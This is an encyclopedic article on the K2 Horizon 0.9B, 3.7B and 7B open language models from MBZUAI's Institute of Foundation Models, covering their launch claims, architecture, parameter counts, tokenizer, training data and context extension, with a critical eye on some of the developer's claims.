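# The K2 Horizon small language models: 0.9B, 3.7B and 7B parameters

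## What the three models are

The 0.9B, 3.7B and 7B are the three smallest of the six language models in the K2 Horizon family. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), a laboratory of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, released the family on 3 September 2026, together with training data and code. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. People use language models to answer questions, work through mathematics, write software and operate other programs. The models' names give their approximate size in billions of parameters, which are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. IFM aims the three models at personal devices such as phones and laptops, and at researchers who want a model small enough to retrain.

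MBZUAI launched IFM in May 2025 by opening a site in Sunnyvale, California, adding to sites already announced in Paris and Abu Dhabi (MBZUAI, 2025). Eric Xing, the university's president, founded IFM. In Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), Xing said the release should set a standard for open publication and show policymakers and regulators that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive."

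The family also has three larger models, the 32B, the 36B-A4B and the 375B-A23B. In its launch statement, MBZUAI (2026) recommended the 32B and the 36B-A4B for local machines and a company's own servers, and the 375B-A23B for demanding business use. The 32B and the three small models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every piece of text. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of the many interchangeable blocks in their networks. The 36B-A4B, for example, uses about 4 billion of its parameters at a time.

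K2 Horizon is unrelated to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The directory of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, lists IFM and Moonshot AI separately. It also lists all six K2 Horizon models as text models, so they do not take in pictures or sound.

### How the models produce text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and IFM recommends a lower temperature for the 0.9B than for the 7B.

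The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the user's question, any accompanying documents and everything the model has written so far. IFM's *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF*, the model card (the documentation page published with a model) for the smallest of the three, gives a limit of 131,072 tokens (128K). IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, the card for the largest, gives 524,288 tokens (512K), and the 3.7B has the same window as the 7B. By the usual rule of thumb, a token is about three quarters of an English word, so the 0.9B could hold roughly 98,000 words, the length of a novel, and the other two about four times as much. Long contexts take a lot of memory, though, and IFM's sample command for running the 7B under vLLM caps the window at 131,072 tokens.

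All three models write out their reasoning before they answer, working through intermediate steps, trying approaches and checking results. The software returns this reasoning separately from the answer. IFM advises users to allow at least 32,768 tokens of output, and it considers a response failed if the reasoning is cut off. A device that produced 20 tokens a second would need about 27 minutes to use the full allowance, although an easy question should take only a fraction of that. Users can ask for less reasoning, but IFM advises against this for evaluation because it lowers accuracy. IFM obtained all the results on its cards at the high setting, so anyone who turns the reasoning down to save time or battery should expect lower scores than the published ones.

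A language model by itself can only write text. With tool use, the model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to search the web or run code, and other software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context. The K2 Horizon models can write these requests in JSON or XML, two common formats for structured data. A harness is the software that supplies the tools and prompts during a test. An agent is a model that works towards a goal through many rounds of requests and results. Much of what IFM claims for the 3.7B and 7B models concerns agentic work, especially programming.

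### Three phases of training

IFM published a much fuller account of the family in November 2026, in the technical report *K2-Horizon*. The report divides training into three phases, a division most developers now use.

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing. IFM trains the model to predict each next token in short stretches of web pages, program code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in several languages. The model gets its general command of language and most of its knowledge in this phase.

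In mid-training the models still learn to predict the next token, but the data are more selective and the stretches of text are much longer, which extends the context window from a few thousand tokens to its final size. IFM also adds records of agents at work as soon as the context window begins to grow, though many developers leave such material for the end.

Post-training then trains the model on particular tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program scores the result, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked demonstrations. A third method, distillation, trains one model to match the outputs of another. IFM used it to finish training the 0.9B, with several specialised models as teachers. According to the technical report, the training recipes for the three sizes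 differ most in post-training, because IFM adapted each one to that model's abilities. The 0.9B also had less pre-training and a shorter mid-training phase than the 3.7B and the 7B.

### Open weights and full openness

A model's trained parameters are also called its weights. Some companies keep their weights private, so customers send text to the company's computers and get text back. Reuters gave OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. In an open-weights release, which Reuters associated with some Chinese developers, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine and train it further. A fully open release also includes the training data, the code, the logs of the training runs and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

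The K2 models take their definition of openness from LLM360, an earlier project that included many MBZUAI researchers. In *LLM360 K2*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked that outsiders be able to repeat the work without guesswork, and they even published the exact order of their model's training data and a record of what went wrong during the run. IFM made the scientific case for openness in *K2-V2* (2025), its report on the model before K2 Horizon. It argued that without the training data, researchers can hardly trace a model's strengths and weaknesses to their causes. Published findings on reinforcement learning often disagree, and IFM suspected that the cause is differences in pre-training data that only the developers can inspect.

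Outsiders who have the training data can also search it for test questions that inflated a score. They have to trust the developer on this when only the weights are open.

IFM publishes the K2 Horizon models under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work with few conditions. The same licence covers the datasets, except for TxT360-v2, a collection of web and question-answer text under CC BY 4.0, which requires users to credit the source.

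### Earlier K2 models

The K2 line is older than IFM. Liu and colleagues described the first K2 in January 2025, a model with 65 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. They judged it about equal to Meta's Llama 2 70B. K2-V2 followed in December 2025, with 70 billion parameters and about 12 trillion tokens of pre-training. Its training included reasoning, tool use and long documents from an early stage. On 27 January 2026 MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Think V2, a reasoning model that IFM had made from K2-V2 with the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 and the American chip maker Cerebras. It was the first fully open K2 Think model.

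All three were far too big for a phone. At the usual two bytes per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. Liu and colleagues had suggested that others might distil K2 into smaller models for mobile use. With K2 Horizon, IFM provided small models of its own.

### The launch claims

Claims about language models mostly rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of checking the results, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. For example, AIME 2026 has problems from a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified has bugs in real software for the model to fix. Scores depend on the harness, the amount of reasoning and other settings, so two scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable.

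MBZUAI claimed at the launch that each of the three small models set a new state of the art at its size. It called the 0.9B the best in the industry for its size at mathematics, reasoning and tool use. It also claimed that the 3.7B had the best reasoning of any model under 4 billion parameters, and that the 7B was the best model of any kind under 10 billion. Hector Liu, director of IFM's Silicon Valley laboratory, said developers could "verify every claim we make along the way."

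These claims depend partly on how parameters are counted. The sizes in the names leave out two large tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. With the tables included, the 3.7B has just over 5 billion parameters, which puts it outside the class that MBZUAI said it led. The technical report's main comparison also covers only three rivals to the 7B, which are Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, IBM's Granite 4.2 8B and Google's Gemma 4 12B. Only two of those have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak support for a claim about the whole industry. By November IFM was more careful, writing that the 7B beats open-weight models of similar size on most benchmarks.

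MBZUAI also advertised that generating several tokens at once made the models roughly three times as fast with no loss of quality. In November, IFM reported a speedup of up to 2.2 times from the technique.

The intended devices changed too between September and November, as the table shows.

| Model | Context window | Device at launch (MBZUAI) | Device in November (*K2-Horizon*) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
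| 0.9B | 128K tokens | Watches and glasses | Phones and other devices with little memory | Apache 2.0 |
| 3.7B | 512K tokens | Phones | Consumer hardware | Apache 2.0 |
| 7B | 512K tokens | Phones | Consumer hardware | Apache 2.0 |

At the launch, MBZUAI said the 0.9B was compact enough to run on a watch and the 7B small enough for a phone. Reuters also reported that the smallest model was for smartwatches. In November, IFM said the 0.9B was for phones and did not mention watches. It described the 3.7B and 7B as suited to local assistants and coding tools on consumer hardware, which could include a good phone but better describes a laptop. IFM did not withdraw the earlier claims or explain the change. MBZUAI's launch statement had not named any watch or phone on which the models had been run, or given figures for memory use, tokens per second or battery drain.

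## Network design and true size

The three small K2 Horizon models are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers with the same structure but different parameters. IFM changed little in the standard design. According to *K2-Horizon*, IFM took the number of layers, vector width and attention heads for the 3.7B from Qwen3-4B and for the 7B from Qwen3-8B, both from an earlier Alibaba model family. IFM doesn't name a model that it used in this way for the 0.9B.

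| | 0.9B | 3.7B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 36 | 36 |
| Vector width | 1,536 | 2,560 | 4,096 |
| Query heads | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Key-value heads | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Numbers per head | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Feed-forward width | 5,120 | 10,240 | 12,288 |
| Vocabulary (tokens) | 64,256 | 250,624 | 250,624 |
| Normalisation groups | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Backbone parameters | 0.881 billion | 3.775 billion | 6.946 billion |
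| Input and output tables | 0.197 billion | 1.283 billion | 2.053 billion |
| Stored parameters | 1.078 billion | 5.058 billion | 8.999 billion |

### One token's path through the 7B

A program called the tokenizer splits the user's text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. The model's input table, or embedding, has a row of 4,096 numbers for every token. The model copies the row for the current token, and the 36 layers then modify the copy one after another.

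The two main parts of each layer are attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. The layer adds each part's output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it, so later layers can still use what earlier layers computed.

For attention, the layer multiplies the token's vector by three matrices of parameters to produce queries, keys and values. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and a high score gives that token's value more weight in the result. For a single query, the calculation is

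$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{T}}{\sqrt{128}}\right)V$$

where $q$ is the query, $K$ and $V$ contain the keys and values of all the tokens so far, and 128 is the number of numbers per head. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The 7B does this 32 times in parallel in each layer, with a different query each time. Each of these parallel calculations is a head. A final matrix, the output projection, combines the 32 results into one vector.

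The K2 Horizon models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. In the original transformer, every head had its own set. In the three small models, four heads share each set, so each layer of the 7B computes 32 queries for a token but only eight keys and eight values. The software keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory (the KV cache), and sharing cuts that memory to a quarter. The 3.7B and the 7B have the same number of layers and heads, so they need the same amount of cache for each token. Every layer of the 7B attends to the whole context, whereas Google's DiffusionGemma limits five of every six layers to nearby tokens.

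A query and a key carry no information about word order by themselves. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) supplies it by splitting each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotating each pair, as if it were a point on a plane, through an angle that grows with the token's position. In the 7B, the angle for pair $i$ at position $m$ is

$$m \cdot b^{-2i/128}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \ldots, 63$$

When the layer multiplies a rotated query by a rotated key, the result depends on the tokens' positions only through the distance between them. The first pair turns by one radian per token, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before. The RoPE base $b$ sets how slowly the slowest pairs turn. IFM started with a base of 500,000 and raised the base as it lengthened the context window.

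The 0.9B model needs an extra setting to reach its full context window of 131,072 tokens. The recipe in vLLM's *IFM/K2-Horizon-0.9B* turns on YaRN, which rescales the rotation angles for longer text, with a factor of 16. The alternative recipe without YaRN is limited to 8,192 tokens, a quarter of the output allowance that IFM recommends for reasoning. The recipe in vLLM's *IFM/K2-Horizon-7B* does not use YaRN.

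The feed-forward network expands the vector from 4,096 numbers to 12,288 and then shrinks it back:

$$W_{\text{down}}\left(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\right)$$

The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each produce 12,288 numbers from the vector $x$. The SiLU function, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplying the two lists number by number, so one list controls how much of the other gets through. This arrangement is called SwiGLU. Its three matrices have 151 million parameters in each layer of the 7B, against 42 million for attention, so nearly four fifths of the backbone is in the feed-forward networks. Together they have 193 million parameters per layer, or 6.95 billion across 36 layers, which agrees with IFM's count.

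After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the output table, which also has 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This produces 250,624 scores. Softmax turns them into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token.

### Why the names understate the size

Some language models use one table for both input and output. The K2 Horizon models have two separate ones, and their names count neither, only the rest of the network, or backbone. The stored size of the 7B is therefore

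$$6.95 \text{ billion} + 2 \times 250{,}624 \times 4{,}096 = 6.95 + 2.05 = 9.00 \text{ billion}$$

The same calculation for the 3.7B adds 2 × 250,624 × 2,560, or 1.28 billion, parameters, for a total of 5.06 billion. For the 0.9B it adds 2 × 64,256 × 1,536, or 0.20 billion, for a total of 1.08 billion. The true size is therefore larger than the size in the model's name by 37% for the 3.7B, 29% for the 7B and 20% for the 0.9B.

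IFM lists both counts in its configuration table, where it describes the names as nominal size classes, and it calls the 7B a "7B-core" model on that model's card. The vLLM directory lists the stored sizes. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, deeonline, made compressed copies of the 7B and warned that they were larger than usual for a 7B model because the file was labeled 9.0B.

Which parameter count to use depends on the purpose. The stored size determines how much memory the model needs, because the device has to hold both tables. The number of parameters used to produce each token lies between the backbone count and the stored size, because the model reads only one row of the input table but multiplies by the whole output table. It is about 7.97 billion for the 7B, 4.42 billion for the 3.7B and 0.98 billion for the 0.9B. The backbone count is useful for comparing the main part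 of the network across models with different vocabularies. By that measure, the 7B has 6.9 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B has 7.4 billion, a smaller gap than their names suggest.

With a single shared table, the 7B would have stored about 8 billion parameters and the 3.7B about 4.4 billion. In its description of the architecture, IFM gives no reason for keeping the tables separate.

### Vocabulary and tokenizer

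IFM trained its own tokenizer with byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, so common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Because the single bytes stay in the vocabulary, the tokenizer can represent any text.

The tokenizer's training sample was about 25.2 gigabytes, with 9.9 gigabytes of English, 5.9 of Arabic, 4.2 of code and structured text, and the rest in 16 other languages. IFM chose the large Arabic share to cover the language better than general-purpose multilingual tokenizers do. It also added JSON and Python after finding that its first tokenizer handled them inefficiently. This should help models that write code and tool requests. The tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits. Each vocabulary includes 256 special tokens, of which 50 have a function,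 such as marking the start of a text or a gap in a program, and 206 are spare.

*K2-Horizon* gives the larger vocabulary as 256K in its text and 250,624 in its configuration table. Only the table's figure reproduces the parameter counts.

The same vocabulary takes up a bigger share of a smaller model, because a vocabulary table grows in proportion to the width of the vectors, whereas most matrices in the backbone grow roughly with the square of that width. At the 0.9B's width, two tables of 250,624 rows would have needed 0.77 billion parameters, nearly as many as the backbone, for a total of 1.65 billion. IFM gave the 0.9B a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens because the model was meant for phones with little memory. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller vocabulary saves more than a gigabyte.

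The 0.9B's smaller vocabulary makes its token sequences longer, because the tokenizer has fewer whole words and must build more of them from pieces. IFM's account of the tokenizer does not give the average increase. In one phase of training, IFM used sequences of 40k tokens for the 0.9B and 32k for the other models, so that data prepared for the shorter length would still fit. That allows for up to 25% more tokens. If text were 25% longer in practice, the 0.9B's context window would hold only as much text as about 105,000 tokens of the larger vocabulary, and each answer would take 25% more steps to generate.

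Each step takes less computation, though, because the model has fewer possible tokens to score. With the larger vocabulary, a step would involve about 1.27 billion parameters instead of 0.98 billion, or 29% more. The smaller vocabulary therefore probably slows short conversations little or not at all. In long conversations, the extra tokens also make attention slower and the KV cache larger.

### RMSNorm and Grouped RMSNorm

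The numbers in a vector can grow or shrink a great deal as they pass through dozens of layers, which makes training unstable. Networks control this by normalising the vector, that is, rescaling it to a standard size. Many earlier transformers used LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the numbers and then divides by their standard deviation. Zhang and Sennrich argued in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) that subtracting the average contributes little, and proposed RMSNorm, which only divides. For a vector of $d$ numbers, RMSNorm turns each number $x_j$ into

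$$y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The square root is the root mean square, a measure of the typical size of the numbers. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\gamma_j$ is a scale that the model learns for each position in the vector. According to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), RMSNorm is roughly 5–10% faster than LayerNorm on graphics processors, with equal model quality.

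IFM suggests that unusually large outputs could destabilise training in extreme cases. Before the learned scale is applied, a typical output is around 1, but a single output can approach $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the model's width, if one number accounts for nearly all of the vector's size. This limit is 64 for a model as wide as the 7B.

Grouped RMSNorm divides the vector into $k$ equal groups of $d_g = d/k$ numbers and normalises each group separately. Without the learned scale, which IFM leaves out of its formulas, a number $x_j$ in group $g$ becomes

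$$y_j = \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d_g}\sum_{i \in g} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The limit is now $\sqrt{d_g}$. The 7B has four groups of 1,024 numbers, so its limit falls from 64 to 32. The 3.7B has two groups of 1,280, so its limit falls from about 51 to about 36. With one group, the 0.9B uses ordinary RMSNorm, so its limit stays at about 39.

For example, ordinary RMSNorm turns the vector (8, 0, 1, 1) into about (1.97, 0, 0.25, 0.25), whose largest value is close to the limit of 2. Normalizing the original vector in two groups of two gives about (1.41, 0, 1, 1). The outlier is smaller than under ordinary RMSNorm, but the small numbers are four times as large, because each group is scaled to the same typical size. Grouping therefore discards some information about the groups' relative sizes. The learned scale can restore a fixed difference between groups, but not one that varies from token to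 token.

There is little evidence that grouping helps. IFM writes that it "substantially improves training stability" at many sizes, but its accounts of the architecture and the training runs do not compare the same model with and without it. The number of times IFM had to rewind pre-training does not settle the question, because the models also differ in size and learning rate. The 7B needed 43 rewinds and the 32B needed 13, although both have four groups and saw the same data in the same order. The 0.9B, which has no grouping, needed three in a run a little over half as long.

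IFM also used Grouped RMSNorm inconsistently. The introduction to *K2-Horizon* lists it as a feature of the whole family, but the configuration table shows a single group for both the 0.9B and the 375B-A23B. The 375B-A23B is the widest of the six models, with a limit of about 78, so by IFM's own argument grouping should have helped it most.

There is also a theoretical reason for caution. *Spike No More* (2023) found that RMSNorm can enlarge gradients, which the training program uses to adjust each parameter, by a factor of one divided by the root mean square of the input. It also found that a 350-million-parameter model with RMSNorm had sudden jumps in its training error at much the same points as one with LayerNorm. Grouping limits the outputs but not this factor. The smallest group's root mean square can never exceed that of the whole vector, so grouping can even increase the maximum factor.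 Grouping may still help in practice, but only a controlled comparison would show whether it does.

Normalising in groups has precedents. *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (2023) defined a "Group RMSnorm" as a component for simulating one model inside another.

### Features found only in the 36B-A4B

The three small models lack the two other architectural features that IFM introduced with the family, mixture-of-value attention (MoVA) and a softplus gate. Ordinary attention uses a single matrix to turn a token's vector into values. MoVA has 64 such matrices, and for each token it mixes the results of four chosen by a small routing network. The softplus gate multiplies the output of attention by learned factors. Gates often use the sigmoid function, which keeps every factor between 0 and 1 and so can only weaken the output. Softplus has no upper limit, so the gate can also strengthen the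 output.

Only the 36B-A4B has either feature. IFM found that it nearly matched the 32B while using about a seventh as many parameters for each token, but this result does not apply to the small models. deeonline's page wrongly describes the 7B's architecture as MoVA. SGLang's *K2 Horizon*, a guide for another program that runs language models, lists all three small models as dense and only the 36B-A4B as MoVA. Software that runs the 3.7B or the 7B still has to support Grouped RMSNorm, because ordinary RMSNorm would produce different numbers in every layer.

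## Pre-training and context extension

According to *K2-Horizon*, IFM pre-trained the 3.7B and the 7B on 21.92 trillion tokens each and the 0.9B on 5.03 trillion. The figure of about 20 trillion that some press accounts gave for all six models is roughly right for four of them, but too high for the 0.9B and for the 375B-A23B, which had about 15 trillion. MBZUAI gave no token counts at the launch. The 0.9B's recipe differs from that of the other two small models at almost every step, although MBZUAI said at the launch that all six models share a training methodology.

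| | 0.9B | 3.7B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training tokens | 5.03 trillion | 21.92 trillion | 21.92 trillion |
| Tokens per backbone parameter | 5,710 | 5,810 | 3,160 |
| Training steps | 600,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Tokens per step | 8.4 million | 19.9 million | 19.9 million |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| Learning rate after warm-up | Falls to 10% of peak | Constant | Constant |
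| Mid-training tokens | 0.59 trillion | 1.91 trillion | 1.91 trillion |

### Tokens per parameter

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind arrived at a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The 7B model was trained at nearly 160 times that ratio, and the 0.9B and 3.7B models at almost 290 times.

The rule tells a developer with a fixed amount of computing for training which model size gives the lowest prediction error. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the 7B's pre-training took about

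$$6 \times 6.95 \times 10^{9} \times 21.92 \times 10^{12} \approx 9.1 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. Under the rule, the same computing would have gone into a model with about 87 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. That model would probably have been better. But it would have filled about 174 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and every token it generated would have needed more than 12 times as much computation.

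The rule does not account for the resources needed to run the model. The model is trained once, but a larger model uses more memory, time and battery every time it runs. The memory of a phone or laptop also strictly limits the model's size. More data is then one of the main ways left to improve the model, even though each extra trillion tokens helps less than the one before.

### The training data

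Web text makes up about a third of the pre-training data for the 3.7B and 7B models. IFM scored 7.75 billion web documents with three quality classifiers and kept each document's best score, so a high score from one classifier was enough to put a document in the top tier, which has 980 billion tokens. IFM ended its longer documents with a few questions, such as how many times the letter g occurs in the text, and used a program to compute the answers. About 7% of the pre-training mix is multilingual text, in 17 languages.

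The biggest change from *K2-V2* is the amount of synthetic text, which other language models wrote. IFM's pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of it across the family:

- **Mathematics.** IFM collected about 250 million problems and had two larger models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solve them with their reasoning written out. This gave 1.2 trillion tokens. GPT-OSS-120B then rewrote Qwen3's solutions as study guides and dialogues, for another 2.1 trillion.
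- **Programming.** GPT-OSS-120B wrote 259 million tasks, each from a random combination of a known algorithm, a snippet of real code and settings such as difficulty and subject area. It then solved them. Solutions of up to 15,500 tokens went into pre-training, and IFM kept longer ones, 543 billion tokens in all, for mid-training.
- **Reasoning and planning in prose.** For about 6 million questions, IFM retrieved relevant web documents and had GPT-OSS-120B write texts based on them, including legal memoranda, counterfactual arguments and project plans. This set has 3.18 trillion tokens.

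Some of the public web data that IFM used is also synthetic. About three quarters of the tokens it took from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC collections are rephrasings, translations and question-answer pairs generated from web pages. The corpus may therefore contain more than 10 trillion tokens of machine-written text.

Synthetic text easily becomes repetitive at this scale. IFM checked for repetition by compressing the data, because repetitive text compresses better. Reasoning texts from its final pipeline came close to natural web text and code in how much they compressed. This test detects repeated wording but can miss the same idea in different words. More than 80% of the mathematics problems came from automatic generators, so they are less varied than one might expect from their number. Questions about prime numbers and prime factors were 4% of the problems but accounted for 59% of the Qwen3 solutions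 that ran over the length limit.

Nearly 17% of the corpus, or about 3.7 trillion tokens, consists of problems with explicit reasoning. IFM introduced such material in mid-training for K2-V2 and moved it into pre-training for K2 Horizon. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviors a model already shows some of the time, and IFM hypothesizes that a model that has seen more kinds of reasoning will have more behaviors to strengthen. As a result, the small models learned much of their reasoning by imitating larger models from other companies, long before post-training began.

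### Training on unchecked answers

For most of this material, IFM removed only defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as solutions that break off or keep repeating the same text. It did not check the mathematics solutions against known answers or run the generated programs.

IFM argues that a language model learns from every token, not from the document as a whole. A solution that ends in the wrong answer can still contain thousands of tokens of valid algebra and correct notation. Discarding such solutions would lose this useful text to avoid a few bad tokens. It would also make the data less varied, because wrong answers are more common on hard problems.

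This works best if the errors are scattered and random. But an early mistake in a proof can make every later step depend on something false. Two teacher models that solve hundreds of millions of problems will also repeat some mistakes many times, and the model can learn a repeated mistake as easily as a fact. IFM's account of the pre-training data includes no comparison between filtered and unfiltered solutions, so the argument is plausible but untested there.

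### Choosing the mix

IFM compared three mixes of the same sources. The mix that *K2-Horizon* calls SFT-heavy has the most text in the style of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| Share of training tokens | Web-heavy | Instruction-heavy | Maths-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 36.8% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Instruction data | 4.1% | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| Maths reasoning | 12.7% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| Code reasoning | 11.6% | 9.9% | 14.0% |
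| Source code | 13.4% | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| Reasoning and planning in prose | 16.4% | 19.0% | 12.5% |
| Multilingual text | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Predicted mean score of a 7B | 53.6 | 51.3 | 53.1 |

When IFM trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mix did best, averaging 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, compared with 36.6 for the web-heavy mix. IFM suspected that the ranking would change with more training and larger models, because instruction data help quickly and then stop helping.

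To test this with little compute, IFM trained 33 small models on each mix, with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters and 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. It fitted formulas that predict a model's error on held-out text from its size and token count, then extrapolated to 20 trillion tokens. A second set of formulas, fitted to earlier experiments, converted the predicted errors into benchmark scores. The web-heavy mix now ranked first at all three target sizes, and IFM chose it. For the final runs, IFM shifted about four percentage points of the mix from web text to multilingual text and mathematics.

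The extrapolation is very long, since the small runs used at most 59 billion tokens and the target is about 340 times that. The smallest target model, at 3.6B parameters, is not much larger than the largest test model, but it has more than 90 times as many tokens per parameter as any test model. IFM reports no full-size run on either of the other mixes. The predicted half-point lead over the maths-heavy mix at 7B is too small to rely on, although the lead over the instruction-heavy mix is larger. IFM concluded that new and varied data had mattered more than the proportions.

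IFM gives the final mix for the other five models but not for the 0.9B. The 0.9B is smaller than the 1.5B models that did best on instruction data, and it was trained on far fewer tokens than the 20 trillion in the predictions. The case for a web-heavy mix may therefore not apply to it.

### Removing benchmark questions

A model trained on a test's questions can score well by memorizing them. IFM searched its data for runs of eight tokens that also appear in test items from 208 benchmarks. It extended each match as far as possible and scored the overlap, giving more weight to rare phrases. It then removed every document that scored at least 0.85, but only for 18 benchmarks, which have 27 entries in its registry.

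Benchmark contamination was rare. IFM removed 88,625 documents from 30 datasets, and no dataset had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents. MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two large tests of general knowledge, accounted for about 85% of the matches, while GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025 had none. When IFM compiled these figures, it still had to remove another 8,462 documents from the instruction data and the Arabic corpus.

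IFM acknowledges that the search misses paraphrased or translated questions. This matters more than usual because so much of the corpus is rewritten and translated text.

IFM describes the 18 benchmarks as those it reports results on, but it also reports scores on AIME 2026 and IFEval, which are not among the 27 entries. The AIME 2026 problems are recent, so they are less likely to have appeared in the training data. IFEval tests whether a model follows requirements such as a word limit or a forbidden word. IFM took no prompts from the test, but it generated 44 billion tokens of training data with requirements modelled on IFEval's categories. High IFEval scores therefore partly reflect training on that kind of question.

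### Learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and makes slow progress if it is too low. Testing several rates at full size would be too expensive, so IFM tested them on small models and found that the best rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of backbone parameters $N$:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto N^{-1/2}$$

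IFM used a peak learning rate of 0.0008 for the 0.9B and 0.0003 for the 7B. These rates are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of backbone size. The 7B's backbone is 7.9 times as large as the 0.9B's, and dividing 0.0008 by the square root of 7.9 gives about 0.00028.

IFM also adjusted weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step so that the effect of old updates fades. The time this takes, as a fraction of the whole run, is

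$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\,\lambda\,T}$$

where $\eta$ is the peak learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $T$ is the number of steps. It comes to about 5% of the run for the 7B and 4% for the 3.7B. For these two and the two mid-sized models, IFM made $\tau$ shrink with the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. The 0.9B's value, about 2%, is little more than half of what that rule would give.

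In all three runs the learning rate rose to its peak over the first 3,000 steps. The 0.9B's rate then followed a cosine curve, falling slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\text{peak}}\left[0.1 + 0.45\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\right]$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps since the warm-up ended, and $T$ is the total number of steps after the warm-up. The formula gives the peak rate at $t = 0$ and a tenth of it at $t = T$.

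The 3.7B and 7B models stayed at the peak learning rate until the end of pre-training. A constant rate lets developers extend a run without fixing its length in advance, but a high rate keeps the parameters moving around a good solution instead of settling into it. To cancel out some of this movement, IFM averaged the last four checkpoints, saved 4,000 steps apart, and started mid-training from the average.

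### Extending the context window

All three models were limited to 8,192 tokens of context during pre-training. Mid-training lengthened this in stages.

| Stage | 0.9B | 3.7B and 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40K context, 0.39 trillion tokens | 32K context, 1.10 trillion tokens |
| 2 | 128K context, 0.20 trillion tokens | 128K context, 0.50 trillion tokens |
| 3 | None | 512K context, 0.11 trillion tokens |
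| 4 | None | 512K context, 0.20 trillion tokens |

The data shifted towards long documents, reasoning, code and records of agents at work. Stage 1 also completed the postponed learning-rate decay for the 3.7B and 7B models. Their learning rate rose back to its pre-training peak, fell linearly to a tenth of that peak, and stayed there for the remaining stages. The 0.9B model had an extra phase of about 2,000 steps before its two stages, and in each stage its learning rate fell to 1% of that stage's peak. IFM stopped extending the 0.9B model's context at 128K tokens to limit its memory use on phones.

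A longer context also needs slower rotation in the position encoding. Once a pair of numbers has turned through a full circle, it repeats its positions, so by itself it cannot distinguish a nearby token from one a full turn away. With the pre-training RoPE base of 500,000, 29 of the 64 pairs in each of the 7B's attention heads turn less than once over 8,192 tokens, but only eight would over 524,288 tokens. IFM raised the base to 1 million in stage 1 and 10 million from stage 2 onwards. With a base of 10 million, 19 pairs turn less than once over 524,288 tokens.

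The two 512K stages used about 0.31 trillion tokens, or 1.3% of the 7B's pre-training and mid-training tokens. The 7B did not train at that length until stage 3, although IFM's model card describes the 512K window as native "from the midtraining stages onward". Earlier checkpoints should therefore have a shorter window.

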